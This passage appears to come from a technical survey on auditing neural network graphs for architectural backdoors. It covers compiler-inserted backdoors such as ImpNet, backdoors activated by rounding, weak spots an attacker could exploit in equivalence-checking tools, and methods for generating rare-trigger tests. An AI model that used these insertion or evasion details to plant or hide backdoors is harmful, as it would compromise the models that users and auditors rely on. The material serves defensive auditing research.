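The constant 0.2 does not appear in the original model, but the two formulas are equal apart from rounding. An auditor can confirm this by hand for one fusion, though a large model may contain hundreds.

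Two ONNX exports of the same PyTorch model may have different graphs even if nobody has tampered with either, because PyTorch has two ONNX exporters, which the user chooses between with a flag. According to *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026), a raw PyTorch export contains identity nodes, redundant constants and type conversions that have no effect, all of which a separate simplifier can remove.

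Kumar and Jha (2026), in *FORGE-UGC*, measured how much their compiler's optimisations shrink the graphs of six language models. The number of nodes fell by between 16.7% and 21.9%. GPT-2, the smallest model, went from 403 nodes to 333. If someone added the 24 operators of the worked example to the optimised version, it would still have 46 fewer nodes than the original. Counting nodes is therefore no use, and the auditor has to account for each difference.

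Legitimate changes, such as compiling or converting a model, have a much smaller effect on what it computes. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three standard compilers and compared the outputs on 100 random test inputs. The largest differences in each setting were between about a trillionth and a millionth, and no decision changed. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) tested 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision, using 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences, and also found no changed decisions.

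If a model's decision changes after a full-precision conversion, that is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove tampering. Chen and colleagues found that compilation changed predictions in 31 of 100 popular models when they searched for inputs on which a model scores two answers almost equally. Unchanged decisions are much weaker evidence of a clean model than changed decisions are of tampering, because ordinary test inputs are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

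Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, makes outputs harder to compare. Rane found that 8-bit conversions that preserved an image classifier's accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of its decisions. Accuracy stayed about the same because new errors and corrected errors nearly cancelled out.

The result of quantization also depends on the calibration data, a sample of inputs that the converter uses to choose number ranges. Two 8-bit versions of the classifier ResNet-50, made with the same method but different calibration data, classified 3.4% of the images differently. An auditor should therefore compare the graphs before quantization if possible and check the quantization step separately.

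In the conversions that kept accuracy, most of the decisions that changed were on inputs where the original model was nearly undecided. If such a conversion changes a confident decision, the auditor should look at that input more closely. This pattern did not hold for two smaller networks whose accuracy fell sharply in the 8-bit conversion.

### ImpNet: a clean source and a backdoored build

Comparison is especially useful when a model is clean at one stage of its production and backdoored at the next. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated such a case with a malicious version of the TVM compiler, which added a backdoor to a model whose training data, weights and original graph were all clean.

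TVM represents a model as a high-level graph, then translates it into lower-level operations and finally into machine code. ImpNet inserts its extra branch into the high-level graph. The branch checks the input for the trigger and uses an arithmetic condition, like the one in *DeepPayload*, to choose the output.

Clifford and colleagues consider three ways a victim could end up with such a model. The victim might download a model that someone else compiled, or install a ready-made compiler without checking its source code. An attacker could also hide the backdoor in code they contribute to an honest compiler project, such as support for a new type of processor.

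The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In an image, it occupies a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour channels. Each of the 300 values either equals a base value or differs from it by one step, too little for a person to see. Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of yes-or-no guesses that someone who knew the type of trigger would still have to get right. The image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, which means there are about 2 × 10^90 possible patterns, too many for anyone to find the right one by trial and error.

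In text, the trigger is the spacing between repeated words, such as seven uses of "and". If each gap can have nine lengths, there are 9^7 possible patterns, or about 4.8 million (22 bits). The chosen pattern did not occur in a Wikipedia dataset, so an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. But a computer could try 4.8 million texts, so an auditor who knew the type of trigger might find this one. Clifford and colleagues say only that 22 bits would deter a casual defender.

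The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs in both the image and the text tests, and accuracy on clean inputs did not fall. Checks of the training data or the original model could not find it, because it did not exist until compilation.

Clifford and colleagues then used a tool that turns machine code back into readable code to look for the backdoor in a compiled version of the language model BERT. The top-level structure was the same as in a clean build. One function called three additional functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. A reader could get some idea of what these functions did from their names, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model could remove the names. Clifford and colleagues concluded that finding the backdoor in compiled code is generally intractable, though possible for someone who already knows the precise attack.

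They also considered other defences. A digital signature proves who released a file, but an honest company may unknowingly sign the output of a malicious compiler. Running the model a second time with slight noise added to the input could disrupt the trigger and expose a changed answer, but this doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that withstands the noise. Reading the compiler's source code could work if the malicious code is in the source, but few people do this for such large programs.

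They conclude that some backdoors, including ImpNet, can be found reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. They base this on a review of known defences and the inspection of one compiled model, not on a blind search like the one by Puschner and colleagues, but their argument about where to look is still convincing. At the insertion stage, the auditor can compare the graph that enters the compiler with the graph that comes out, and the added branch has no counterpart in the input graph. After translation into machine code, the same branch is a few hundred lines among tens of thousands.

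The comparison needs a trustworthy view of the compiler's graph. ONNX Runtime can save its optimised graph to a file, but a malicious compiler could save a clean graph and run a different one. Rebuilding the model with the same compiler would not help, because both builds would contain the same backdoor. The auditor needs a clean copy of the compiler to compare against. The additional 600 lines would then be noticeable even in the compiled code.

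Comparison is less effective against a backdoor that an honest compiler activates. Chen and colleagues built models whose backdoor had no effect before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing at that stage. After compilation, the trigger worked every time. The attack exploits tiny rounding differences caused by normal optimisation, so every change to the graph has a legitimate explanation, and an auditor who only compares graphs would approve the result.

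### Auditing one's own build and auditing a download

A maker auditing its own build can make the best use of comparison, because it has the source code, the file from every stage, the exact versions of its tools and the calibration data. It can compare each file with the one from the stage before, so each list of differences is short and comes from a known step. ONNX Runtime's optimised graphs depend on the settings and the processor, so the maker should record those too. For any remaining differences, a proof that the two graphs give the same output for every input would be stronger than a manual explanation. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) applies this approach to errors that compilers introduce by accident.

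Such an audit can find whatever someone added after the first trusted stage. It misses a backdoor that an employee wrote into the original model code, or one that came with another developer's component, because every later version contains the same operators.

A user who downloads a model has a trusted reference to compare it with only in some cases. The most promising case is a converted copy of a well-known model. The backdoor that redirects tool calls, for instance, was in a modified ONNX version of Microsoft's Phi-4. A user could export Microsoft's original release to ONNX and look for operators that only the modified version contains. But the user would probably not know which exporter, settings or calibration data whoever converted the copy had used, and would have to explain many more differences than a maker would. The comparison would also show only that the copy matches Microsoft's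 release, which the user would still have to trust. If a model exists only as the downloaded file, the user has to find a substitute for the reference or use methods that don't need one.

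## Proving that two model graphs compute the same function

Explaining every difference between two large graphs by hand is slow. Chip designers leave much of this work to equivalence checking, in which a program tries to prove that two designs give the same output for every input. If they don't, the program produces an input for which the outputs differ.

### How a solver compares two circuits

Engineers connect both circuits to the same inputs and add a gate that outputs 1 whenever the circuits' outputs differ. They then give the combined circuit to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, and ask it one question:

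```
Is there an input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x)?
```

Here f is the trusted circuit and g is the suspect one. If the solver finds an input on which their outputs differ, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running both circuits. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. The solver can also run out of time or memory, which leaves the question open.

Jayasena and Mishra, in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, give an example of an honest change, in which a circuit with four inputs becomes shorter:

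```
before:  (((C AND B) OR (A AND NOT C)) AND A) OR (D AND A)
after:   (A AND B) OR (A AND NOT C) OR (D AND A)
```

A solver can check two cases instead of all sixteen inputs. If A is 0, both circuits output 0. If A is 1, both reduce to "B OR NOT C OR D". These cases cover every input, so the circuits are equivalent.

The same paper shows a simple trojan that flips the circuit's output when two rare signals, p and q, are both active. The outputs of the clean and altered circuits differ exactly when "p AND q" is true, so any input the solver finds that makes them differ also activates the trojan.

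A test would have to hit such an input by chance, whereas a solver works backwards from the condition, so the condition's rarity matters little. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared random testing with formal checking on a circuit that recognises handwritten digits in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*. Their trojans wait for a specific input sequence and then for a set number of clock cycles. Seven days of random simulation never activated them, but a formal tool found them in 0.3 seconds on average. The tool checked rules about where data may flow, not equivalence with a clean circuit, but it also covered every case and so didn't have to hit the trigger by chance.

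The main limit is the solver's capacity. Each additional input bit doubles the number of possible inputs, and in the worst case no known method avoids this growth. Engineers therefore look for internal points where the two circuits should carry the same signal, and prove the pieces between those points equivalent one at a time. This works poorly unless the circuits have a similar structure, and multipliers are especially hard. Trojans with memory, such as counters, are also difficult because the circuits may agree for a long time before they differ.

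Jayasena and Mishra list equivalence checking among the promising ways to find trojans, but warn that too many rare signals in a design can make all existing methods fail. This warning applies more to test generation than to equivalence checking, which depends more on the solver's capacity and on a clean reference.

### The trigger as a counterexample

In the four-input model from the worked example, f is the clean graph and g the backdoored one. The auditor first has to decide which values to compare. The backdoored graph subtracts the highest score from all the scores, so its raw scores differ from the clean ones on almost every input. A solver that compared the raw scores would probably return one of these harmless differences. The auditor can avoid this by applying the same subtraction to the clean graph. The scores of the other classes then always match, and only class 0 can differ:

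```
score of class 0 in g − score of class 0 in f = (1 − lowest score) × v
```

After the subtraction, no score is above 0, so the factor in brackets is at least 1. The graphs therefore differ exactly when v is 1. The solver works backwards from v = 1 through the detector's gates and returns the input 1, 0, 0, 0, which is the trigger. If the auditor excludes this input and runs the solver again, it proves that no other input makes the graphs differ.

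The method works just as well if the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1. Random testing would then have practically no chance of generating the exact input 1, 0, 0, 0, but the backward reasoning stays the same.

Comparing only the predicted classes is riskier. Suppose the clean model already predicts class 0 for the input 1, 0, 0, 0. The solver then correctly reports that the two models' predictions agree for all sixteen inputs. The backdoor would become noticeable only after retraining changed the clean model's prediction for that input. To rule this out, the auditor can treat the weights as unknowns and check whether the graphs agree for every input and every set of weights.

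### Rewrite rules that hold for any weights

Compilers already change graphs by applying rewrite rules that should be correct for any weights. Each rule replaces a small group of operators with a group that takes less computation. For example, if A, B and C are matrices, a rule can replace A × B + A × C with A × (B + C), which saves a multiplication and is correct whatever the matrices contain. A conversion that uses only correct rules cannot add a working trigger detector.

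A rule that holds for lists of numbers can fail for tables, which makes it hard to prove a rule for every possible tensor. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. One side of the rule keeps the first half of the entries in each direction, while the other keeps every second entry. Both sides then set an entry to zero unless it is first in at least one direction. In a list, only the first entry keeps its value, so the two sides agree. In a table, the whole first row and first column keep their values, and the two sides have different entries there.

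Earlier tools did not check their rules for tensors of all sizes. TASO, a graph optimiser, derives its rules from a set of basic laws, but according to Arora and colleagues it checks those laws only on small tensors. PET, another optimiser, relies on statistical testing for tensors of fixed size. For each rule, TensorRight computes a number of dimensions beyond which no new kind of error can appear. It then uses a solver to prove the rule for every number of dimensions up to that limit, with each dimension allowed to be any size.

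Arora and colleagues tested TensorRight on 175 rules from XLA, a compiler developed at Google. It proved 115 of them in full generality, almost all within a second. TASO could verify 6 and PET 16, and only for limited sizes. XLA's developers had relied on unit tests and kept some rules narrow to be safe. TensorRight proved a more general version of one rule for which the developers had chosen not to handle a difficult case. However, TensorRight cannot express operators that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as reshape, which is very common in model graphs.

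*Axon* (2026) builds equivalence proofs into the optimiser. Before Axon swaps two neighbouring operators, it constructs the swapped graph and uses a solver to check that the result stays the same. The check adapts TensorRight's method.

Proved rules protect against mistakes by an honest compiler. A malicious compiler could apply all 115 proved rules and then add a branch of its own. The auditor has to compare the whole graphs to find such a branch.

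### Proofs for whole models

The largest proofs of this kind come from work on distributed models. A large model runs on many processors at once, so engineers split its operators into parts and add steps that exchange and combine the results. Mistakes in this process can change the output without any error message. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares the split version with the original graph, which describes the model as if it ran on one processor. It replaces the numbers in both graphs with symbols and uses the Z3 solver to prove that the results are equal for all values.

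No solver could handle a model with hundreds of billions of weights as a single problem. TrainVerify therefore cuts both graphs at matching points, much as chip engineers do with circuits, and proves that the two stages in each pair are equivalent. If every pair is equivalent, so are the complete models. TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. Every entry in a matrix product follows the same formula, so a proof for very small matrices extends to large ones.

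Three other tools rely mainly on rewriting. They put both graphs into one e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. Rewrite rules then merge these groups. If the outputs of the two graphs are eventually in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. Operators with no match in the other graph show where to look for a difference.

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* presents one of these tools, Scalify, which divides a model into layers and reuses a proof whenever a later layer has the same structure. *It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents another, Entangle, which processes the original graph one operator at a time. When Entangle succeeds, it returns a certificate consisting of explicit instructions for recovering the original outputs from those of the split model.

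The third, Emerge, comes closest to an auditor's situation. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) uses it to compare separately written versions of the same model, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and one from vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. The two versions use different operators and store some weight matrices in a different orientation. Emerge infers many of the rewrite rules by running both versions and looking for matching values.

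| Tool | Graphs compared | Models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Original and complete training plan | Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) | 8.0 hours |
| | | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 9.0 hours |
| Scalify | Original and split version for running the model | Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| Entangle | Original and split version | GPT, Qwen2 and Llama 3 | 10 to 245 seconds |
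| Emerge | Transformers and vLLM versions | Five models with up to 12 billion parameters | 11 to 350 seconds |

The running times of TrainVerify and Scalify are not directly comparable. TrainVerify checks a complete training step, with parallelization plans for up to 8,192 graphics processors, and ran on a machine with 1.34 TB of memory. Scalify needed only a six-core processor and 16 GB of memory. The Scalify paper says TrainVerify takes days on the largest Llama model, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours. Either way, whole-graph proofs are practical for some of the largest open models.

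In their tests, TrainVerify found all 14 known bugs, Scalify found 17 of 19 and Emerge found 10 of 13. Scalify and Entangle can fail to prove that two correct graphs are equivalent, so a failed proof is a reason to inspect the operators involved but does not by itself show tampering.

### Where a deliberate backdoor could slip through

These bugs were accidents. An attacker could exploit gaps that matter less when nobody is trying to hide anything.

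Emerge analyzes a graph by running it on test inputs. Two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that those inputs never activated, and it could miss a backdoor inside an *If* operator for the same reason. Its analysis would include a backdoor made of ordinary arithmetic, but Emerge might still accept it. The tool proposes that two values are equal if they match within a tolerance, by default 0.01, and the clean and backdoored outputs match when the trigger is absent. It then tries to prove the proposed rule. If the rule contains operators that the solver cannot model, Emerge tests it on random inputs instead, which would almost certainly miss a rare trigger. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, Emerge proved 64 rules and only tested another 22. An auditor should read each of those 22 rules.

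Entangle checks whether the original outputs can be recovered from the new ones. A graph with an extra output that leaks data could still pass, so the auditor also has to compare the lists of outputs. TrainVerify shrinks tensors on the assumption that an operator treats all parts of a tensor alike. A detector that reads only a few pixels in one corner breaks this assumption, so the auditor would have to check it at full size.

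### Comparing two trained networks

If the two graphs differ too much for rewriting, the auditor can fix the weights at their trained values and compare the resulting functions. A solver can do this exactly, but only for small networks. The common activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the solver has to check two cases for each value ReLU is applied to. Fifty values allow up to 2^50 combinations (about a thousand trillion), and ResNet-18 applies ReLU to more than a million values for one standard-size image. The whole-graph proofs avoid this problem because they match operators without working out what a particular set of weights does.

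Differential verification reduces the work by tracking the difference between the two networks through each layer. Suppose one network computes 2x and the other 2.01x, for x between 0 and 1. Their outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 2.01, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 2.01. Tracking the difference gives 0.01x, which is at most 0.01. The technique works best when the networks have the same layers and nearly the same weights. An added branch has no counterpart in the other network, so its full range of values counts towards the difference.

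For large networks, sampling can replace an exact proof. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a compiled model and its original give different answers on random inputs. The user sets a limit on this rate, such as one input in a thousand. The method draws inputs until it can conclude, at a chosen confidence level, that the true rate is below the limit or clearly above it. If it can't reach either conclusion within a fixed number of samples, it reports no result.

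In one experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues added small random changes to test inputs and set the limit at one in a thousand. Of 840 checks on models from two standard compilers, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 were inconclusive. The confidence calculation is necessary because random tests can miss differences between models. If two models disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random samples still have a 37% chance of showing no disagreement.

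Even a correct verdict provides little evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. If a trigger occurs in one input in a billion, the backdoored model would correctly pass, because that rate is far below the limit of one in a thousand.

Engineers often accept weaker evidence than a proof. *AdNanny* (2026), which presents a language model for advertising tasks, describes rebuilding DeepSeek's model in different training software and comparing the two versions on public benchmarks. The versions scored 88.67% and 88.43% on one benchmark, and the paper cites these scores as evidence of "functional parity". Such a comparison can reveal a serious programming error but not an architectural backdoor.

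### Rounding and tolerance

Computers round the results of most floating-point calculations, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. An optimiser that reorders additions can therefore change a model's output slightly, even though the new formula is mathematically equivalent to the old one.

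TrainVerify avoids the problem by treating values as exact real numbers, and Lu and colleagues explicitly leave rounding errors out of its scope. This is sensible for finding ordinary mistakes, but an attacker could exploit the omission. The backdoor described in the previous section, which an honest compiler activates, depends on tiny rounding differences. A proof about exact numbers would show that the two graphs are equivalent, even though the compiled model behaves differently on a real machine.

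When the auditor compares actual outputs, the question has to include a tolerance, ε:

```
Is there an input x for which |f(x) − g(x)| > ε?
```

In the worked example, the trigger changes the score of class 0 by at least 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 would not hide it if the check covered every input. A more serious weakness is that many numerical checks cover only a small region around a known input. Suppose the auditor takes a picture with a mid-grey corner and proves that the models agree as long as each pixel in that corner changes by at most a tenth of the way to white or black. The black-and-white checkerboard that activates the backdoor by Bober-Irizar and colleagues lies far outside this region, so the proof is correct but does not cover the trigger. Adding more pictures helps only if one of their regions contains the trigger.

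Tolerances are also unsafe when the auditor checks a model in stages, because later stages may amplify a small difference, whereas values that are exactly equal stay equal. A difference of 0.009 would pass a tolerance of 0.01, but a later multiplication by 10,000 would turn it into 90. The invisible-trigger backdoor by Ma and colleagues contains a multiplication by 10,000. The auditor therefore has to calculate how much later stages can amplify a difference, or apply the tolerance only to the final output.

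Quantized copies are never exactly equal to the original, and even untampered ones change some decisions that the original makes by a narrow margin. The auditor should therefore use the solver to check whether the copy can change a decision that the original makes by a wide margin. For large models, it is more practical to prove equality before quantization, then check that each stored number is an original weight, correctly rounded, and that each new operator only converts numbers between formats.

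### If the reference contains the backdoor

An equivalence proof shows only that a model agrees with its reference. The main objection to the method is that if both graphs contain the same trigger detector, they agree on every input, including the trigger. A stronger solver would not help, because the proof would still compare the same two graphs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use the original model as the specification for TrainVerify and assume that it describes the intended behaviour.

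The objection is decisive for a model that exists only as a downloaded file, but much weaker for conversion and compilation, where the source graph is available and the question is whether the new version adds anything. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) describes how compilers such as TVM first check that an ONNX model is valid and then optimise its graph in several steps. An attempt to prove that the graphs before and after these steps are equivalent would fail if the compiler had inserted a branch like ImpNet's. Like a manual comparison, such a proof needs a trustworthy view of the compiler's graph.

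To apply today's tools to ONNX files, an auditor would need a faithful translation of the ONNX graph and rules for its operators. Emerge, for example, reads graphs captured from PyTorch, and Zhan and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to ONNX Runtime or TensorRT.

Equivalence proofs also reduce the number of graphs an auditor has to search for hidden logic. If a company distributes one model in ten converted versions for different devices, and the auditor proves each version equivalent to the source graph, only the source graph still needs to be searched.

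## Testing for triggers that rarely occur

An auditor who has no clean graph can still test the model, since testing needs only a working file. An input that activates the backdoor is direct evidence, because anyone can repeat the result by giving the same input to the same file. But a well-chosen trigger almost never occurs by accident, so chip engineers have put most of their effort into choosing better test inputs.

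### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose a trigger fires only when k conditions hold at the same moment, and each condition holds in a fraction p of random tests. If the conditions are independent, a single test fires the trigger with probability p^k. The chance of at least one hit in n tests is:

```
1 − (1 − p^k)^n
```

If a test meets each trigger condition independently with probability p = 0.1, then on average one test in 10,000 meets all four conditions of a four-condition trigger, and 10,000 tests have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. With eight conditions, that chance falls to 0.01%.

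| Conditions (p = 0.1) | Chance per test | Chance of a hit in 10,000 tests | Time for a 63% chance at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 28 hours |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001% | 32 years |

Real conditions are often not independent. *Trojan Playground* (2023), which presents a learned test generator for chips, describes a chain of four rare signals in a circuit where setting the rarest one also sets the other three. A trigger made of those four signals would be no rarer than the rarest one alone. Other conditions exclude each other, so a trigger that combined them could never fire. The formula is still a good guide to why random testing fails, because each extra condition multiplies the number of tests needed by about ten.

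### MERO

MERO, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2009, was an early attempt to beat these odds. Even the 451-gate benchmark circuit offers more than a billion ways to choose four signals, so MERO does not go through them one by one. It tries to set each rare node to its rare value many times, in the hope that the right combination will occur along the way. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a clean copy of the circuit with 100,000 random inputs and list the rare nodes.
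2. Sort the random inputs by how many rare nodes they set to their rare values.
3. Take the best input and flip its bits one at a time. Keep a flip if it increases the number of rare nodes at their rare values.
4. Add the altered input to the test set if it helps a rare node that has not yet taken its rare value N times.
5. Continue with the next input until every rare node has reached N, or the inputs run out.

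Chakraborty and colleagues mostly used N = 1,000. If a rare value has a probability of 0.1, it takes about 10,000 random tests to see it 1,000 times. In those tests, two independent conditions with this probability would coincide about 100 times, four would coincide about once, and eight would coincide 0.0001 times, which in practice means never. For k independent conditions, each with probability p, the expected number of coincidences is N × p^(k − 1). This number grows only in proportion to N, while each added condition divides it by ten when p = 0.1.

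The experiments used eight benchmark circuits and up to 100,000 randomly chosen trojans for each. For trojans with four trigger nodes, MERO's tests detected 82.8% on average, compared with 72.3% for random inputs and 13.4% for a standard test set for manufacturing defects. MERO's main advantage over random inputs was efficiency, since it needed an average of 14,534 inputs instead of 100,000.

In one circuit, random inputs activated 92.6% of the four-node triggers but exposed only 30.3% of the trojans, because the effects of many activated trojans never reached an output. A model auditor can read a network's intermediate values, and can therefore detect most of the activated backdoors that don't affect an output.

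### Setting many rare nodes at once

*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) gives two reasons why MERO fails on harder triggers. Flipping bits in random inputs almost never sets the rarest nodes to their rare values. Even in a circuit where every rare node took its rare value 1,000 times, the tests activated only 50.6% of the triggers with eight conditions.

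Their method, TARMAC, looks for groups of rare values that a single input can produce together. One input that sets 50 rare nodes covers every trigger made from any of those 50, which includes 230,300 different combinations of four. Lyu and Mishra give a small example with five input bits and four rare conditions, A to D:

| Input | Rare conditions that hold |
|---|---|
| 01000 | A, B and C |
| 01100 | A and D |
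| 11010 | B and D |

These three tests activate every possible trigger made from the four conditions. Any two of A, B and D are compatible, but no input satisfies all three, so an attacker could not use all three together as a trigger. Lyu and Mishra prove that covering all the largest compatible groups always gives the shortest complete test set.

A large circuit has far too many groups of rare conditions to list, so TARMAC samples them. It picks conditions in random order and uses a solver to check whether each can hold together with those already chosen. When it can add no more, the solver returns an input that satisfies the whole group. Sampling doesn't guarantee completeness, but on nine designs with 1,000 eight-condition triggers each, TARMAC activated 93.1% of the triggers on average, compared with 30.7% for MERO and 13.4% for random inputs. In one circuit, a single TARMAC input activated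 more triggers than MERO's 6,820 inputs.

Later methods improved the search for groups. In *DETERRENT*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a program, rewarding it for finding large compatible groups. On four circuits, it activated 95.75% of four-condition triggers, compared with 83.5% for TARMAC. The paper also reports that it reduced the number of tests by a factor of 169 on average, but this figure comes almost entirely from two easy circuits. On the other five, the factor was between 1 and 5.

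In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra use ATPG tools, the industry's standard software for generating manufacturing tests. To test whether a wire is stuck at 1, the tool must find an input that should set the wire to 0. An engineer who wants a rare 0 on a wire can therefore use the tool to generate a test for an imaginary stuck-at-1 defect. Jayasena and Mishra compared two versions of this idea with earlier methods on seven circuits, using trojans with one to six trigger signals.

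| Method | How it chooses inputs | Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|
| MERO | Flips bits of random inputs | 29.8% |
| TARMAC | Samples compatible groups | 72.8% |
| TGRL | Learns which bits to flip | 93.7% |
| ND-ATPG | Solves for each rare node up to N times | 94.2% |
| MC-ATPG | Solves for whole compatible groups | 100% |

Such percentages depend heavily on which trojans the experimenters insert. MERO scored 27.6% here on a circuit where Chakraborty and colleagues had reported 90.2% for four-node trojans, so figures from different papers are not comparable. Large circuits also remain a problem. On two complete processors with about 350,000 and 500,000 signals, MC-ATPG detected only 59% and 55% of the trojans, even though it considered just the 130 rarest signals and ran for more than five days on each processor.

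Most of these experiments generate tests from a clean netlist, which a model auditor doesn't have. However, Lyu and Mishra also ran TARMAC directly on netlists that already contained a trojan. It activated all nine trojans in that test, compared with eight when it worked from the clean netlists. Nine is a small sample, but there is good reason to expect tests to be easier to generate from the suspect design. Jayasena and Mishra note that the trigger's own output may be the rarest signal. If the trojan is already in the netlist, that signal is on the list of rare nodes, and setting it once is enough, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which combination the attacker chose.

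### Rare values in a model graph

The auditor of a model can observe the trigger detector's result because the detector is part of the suspect graph, which makes testing easier. A rare-node test of a model graph would start by running the model on a few thousand ordinary inputs and recording what every operator produces. The auditor would then list the values that rarely or never occur and search for inputs that produce them.

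The four-input model from the worked example, with inputs between 0 and 1, shows how this could work. On ordinary data, its three sign operators would always output 1, which makes them suspicious. The first sign operator receives (1 − a) + b, and the second receives c + d. Their outputs don't show whether a search is getting closer to the trigger, but the auditor can track the two sums they receive. Changing the model's inputs to shrink both sums leads to a = 1 and b, c and d = 0. Both operators then output 0 for the first time, so the third does too, and the backdoor fires. This search keeps every change that helps, as MERO does, but works on numbers instead of bits.

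The list of suspects will contain many false alarms. In one processor, Jayasena and Mishra found that 5,064 of 24,545 apparently rare signals were constants, which they removed by tracing where each value came from. Model graphs also contain constants, for example in tensor shape calculations, and trained networks often have units that never activate on ordinary data. The auditor can remove the constants by similar tracing but has to examine the inactive units.

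Rarity is easy to define for operators with true-or-false outputs. *AdaTest* (2022), another test generator for chips, multiplies a signal's share of ones by its share of zeros and flags the signal if the product is below a threshold. The same rule works for a comparison operator, each branch of an *If* operator, and each alternative of a selection operator.

For real-valued tensors, the auditor can borrow measures from research on testing neural networks. The simplest, neuron coverage, tracks whether each unit has been positive for at least one input. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that neuron boundary coverage instead tracks whether each unit has gone above and below certain bounds. An auditor could set the bounds to the lowest and highest values seen on clean data, so that any value outside them counts as rare.

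*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment that added more and more inputs with a known backdoor trigger to a test set, up to 10%, and checked which coverage measures increased. Those that count values outside the normal range did, as did those that divide the normal range into small sections. Plain neuron coverage hardly changed because, with a threshold of zero, it had already reached 100% on the clean inputs.

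Range-based measures suit the checkerboard backdoor by Bober-Irizar and colleagues particularly well, because its detector outputs a very large number when the trigger is present. They work less well for a detector that outputs only 0 or 1, unless the auditor treats any value other than the usual one as rare. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) criticises most such measures for reducing continuous values to a few discrete states and for looking at each unit separately. It also notes that test sets with higher coverage do not always find more faults.

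*TensorFuzz* also used coverage to guide the search. It brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. In this technique, a program repeatedly alters inputs and saves those that make the software do something new. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) applied a similar idea to backdoors by following the units that contribute most to a network's output. In its running example, the program started from a handwritten 0 and altered the picture step by step. After 8 rounds, the most influential path through the network had changed, but the output was still 0. After 30 rounds, the path matched the one the real trigger uses, and the output was 9, the attacker's chosen label.

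These experiments used backdoors that a network had learned from poisoned data. They suggest that searching for unusual internal behaviour is feasible, but they give no detection rate for operators added to a graph.

The auditor could also skip the search and set a suspicious value directly. Chip testers do something similar with a scan chain, extra circuitry that lets them load values straight into a chip's registers. Jayasena and Mishra tested ten trojans hidden in rarely used branches of an encryption circuit. Their method took hours to cover between 20% and 100% of the rare branches without a scan chain, but at most 11 seconds to cover all of them with one. An auditor can cut a model graph at any point and feed in any value to quickly see what a branch would do. However, a real input may never be able to activate that branch, so the auditor still has to find one that does or explain why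 the branch is there.

### Are 22 bits out of reach?

Clifford and colleagues put ImpNet's text trigger at 22 bits and its image trigger at 300. If the auditor knows the type of trigger, 22 bits are few enough to search exhaustively. A program that checks 1,000 short texts per second would test all 4.8 million spacings in 80 minutes.

An auditor could search even faster by testing many patterns in one text, because ImpNet's detector accepts the pattern anywhere in the text. A text of 512 tokens can hold about 100 uses of "and" spaced five tokens apart on average, which gives about 95 overlapping runs of seven gaps. About 50,000 well-arranged texts would cover every pattern. The detector also accepts any repeated word, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which one the attacker would use.

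The difficulty is knowing what type of trigger to look for. Someone who sees only the model's answers would also have to consider rare words, particular sentences, writing styles and many other possibilities. The 22 bits measure only the search that remains once the type is known.

Trying every pattern for the 300-bit trigger at a billion tests per second would take more than 10^73 years if the auditor learned nothing from near misses. But the names of ImpNet's compiled functions indicate that the detector compares the values in each patch with the required pattern and then checks whether all the comparisons are true. An auditor who could see the separate comparisons could find the trigger in a few hundred steps by changing one value at a time and keeping each change that made another comparison true.

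This shortcut works only if the comparisons are still separate in the graph. In the build that Clifford and colleagues examined, the compiler had merged them with the final check into one function. They describe their triggers as undetectable to someone who treats the model as a black box, and finding a 300-bit trigger that way is infeasible. A trigger that relies on cryptography can prevent even an auditor with the full graph from telling whether a search is getting closer to it.

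### Reconstructing the trigger from the model's answers

A separate line of research uses optimisation to try to find the trigger. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) trace it back to Neural Cleanse in their survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier assign many different inputs to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a trigger.

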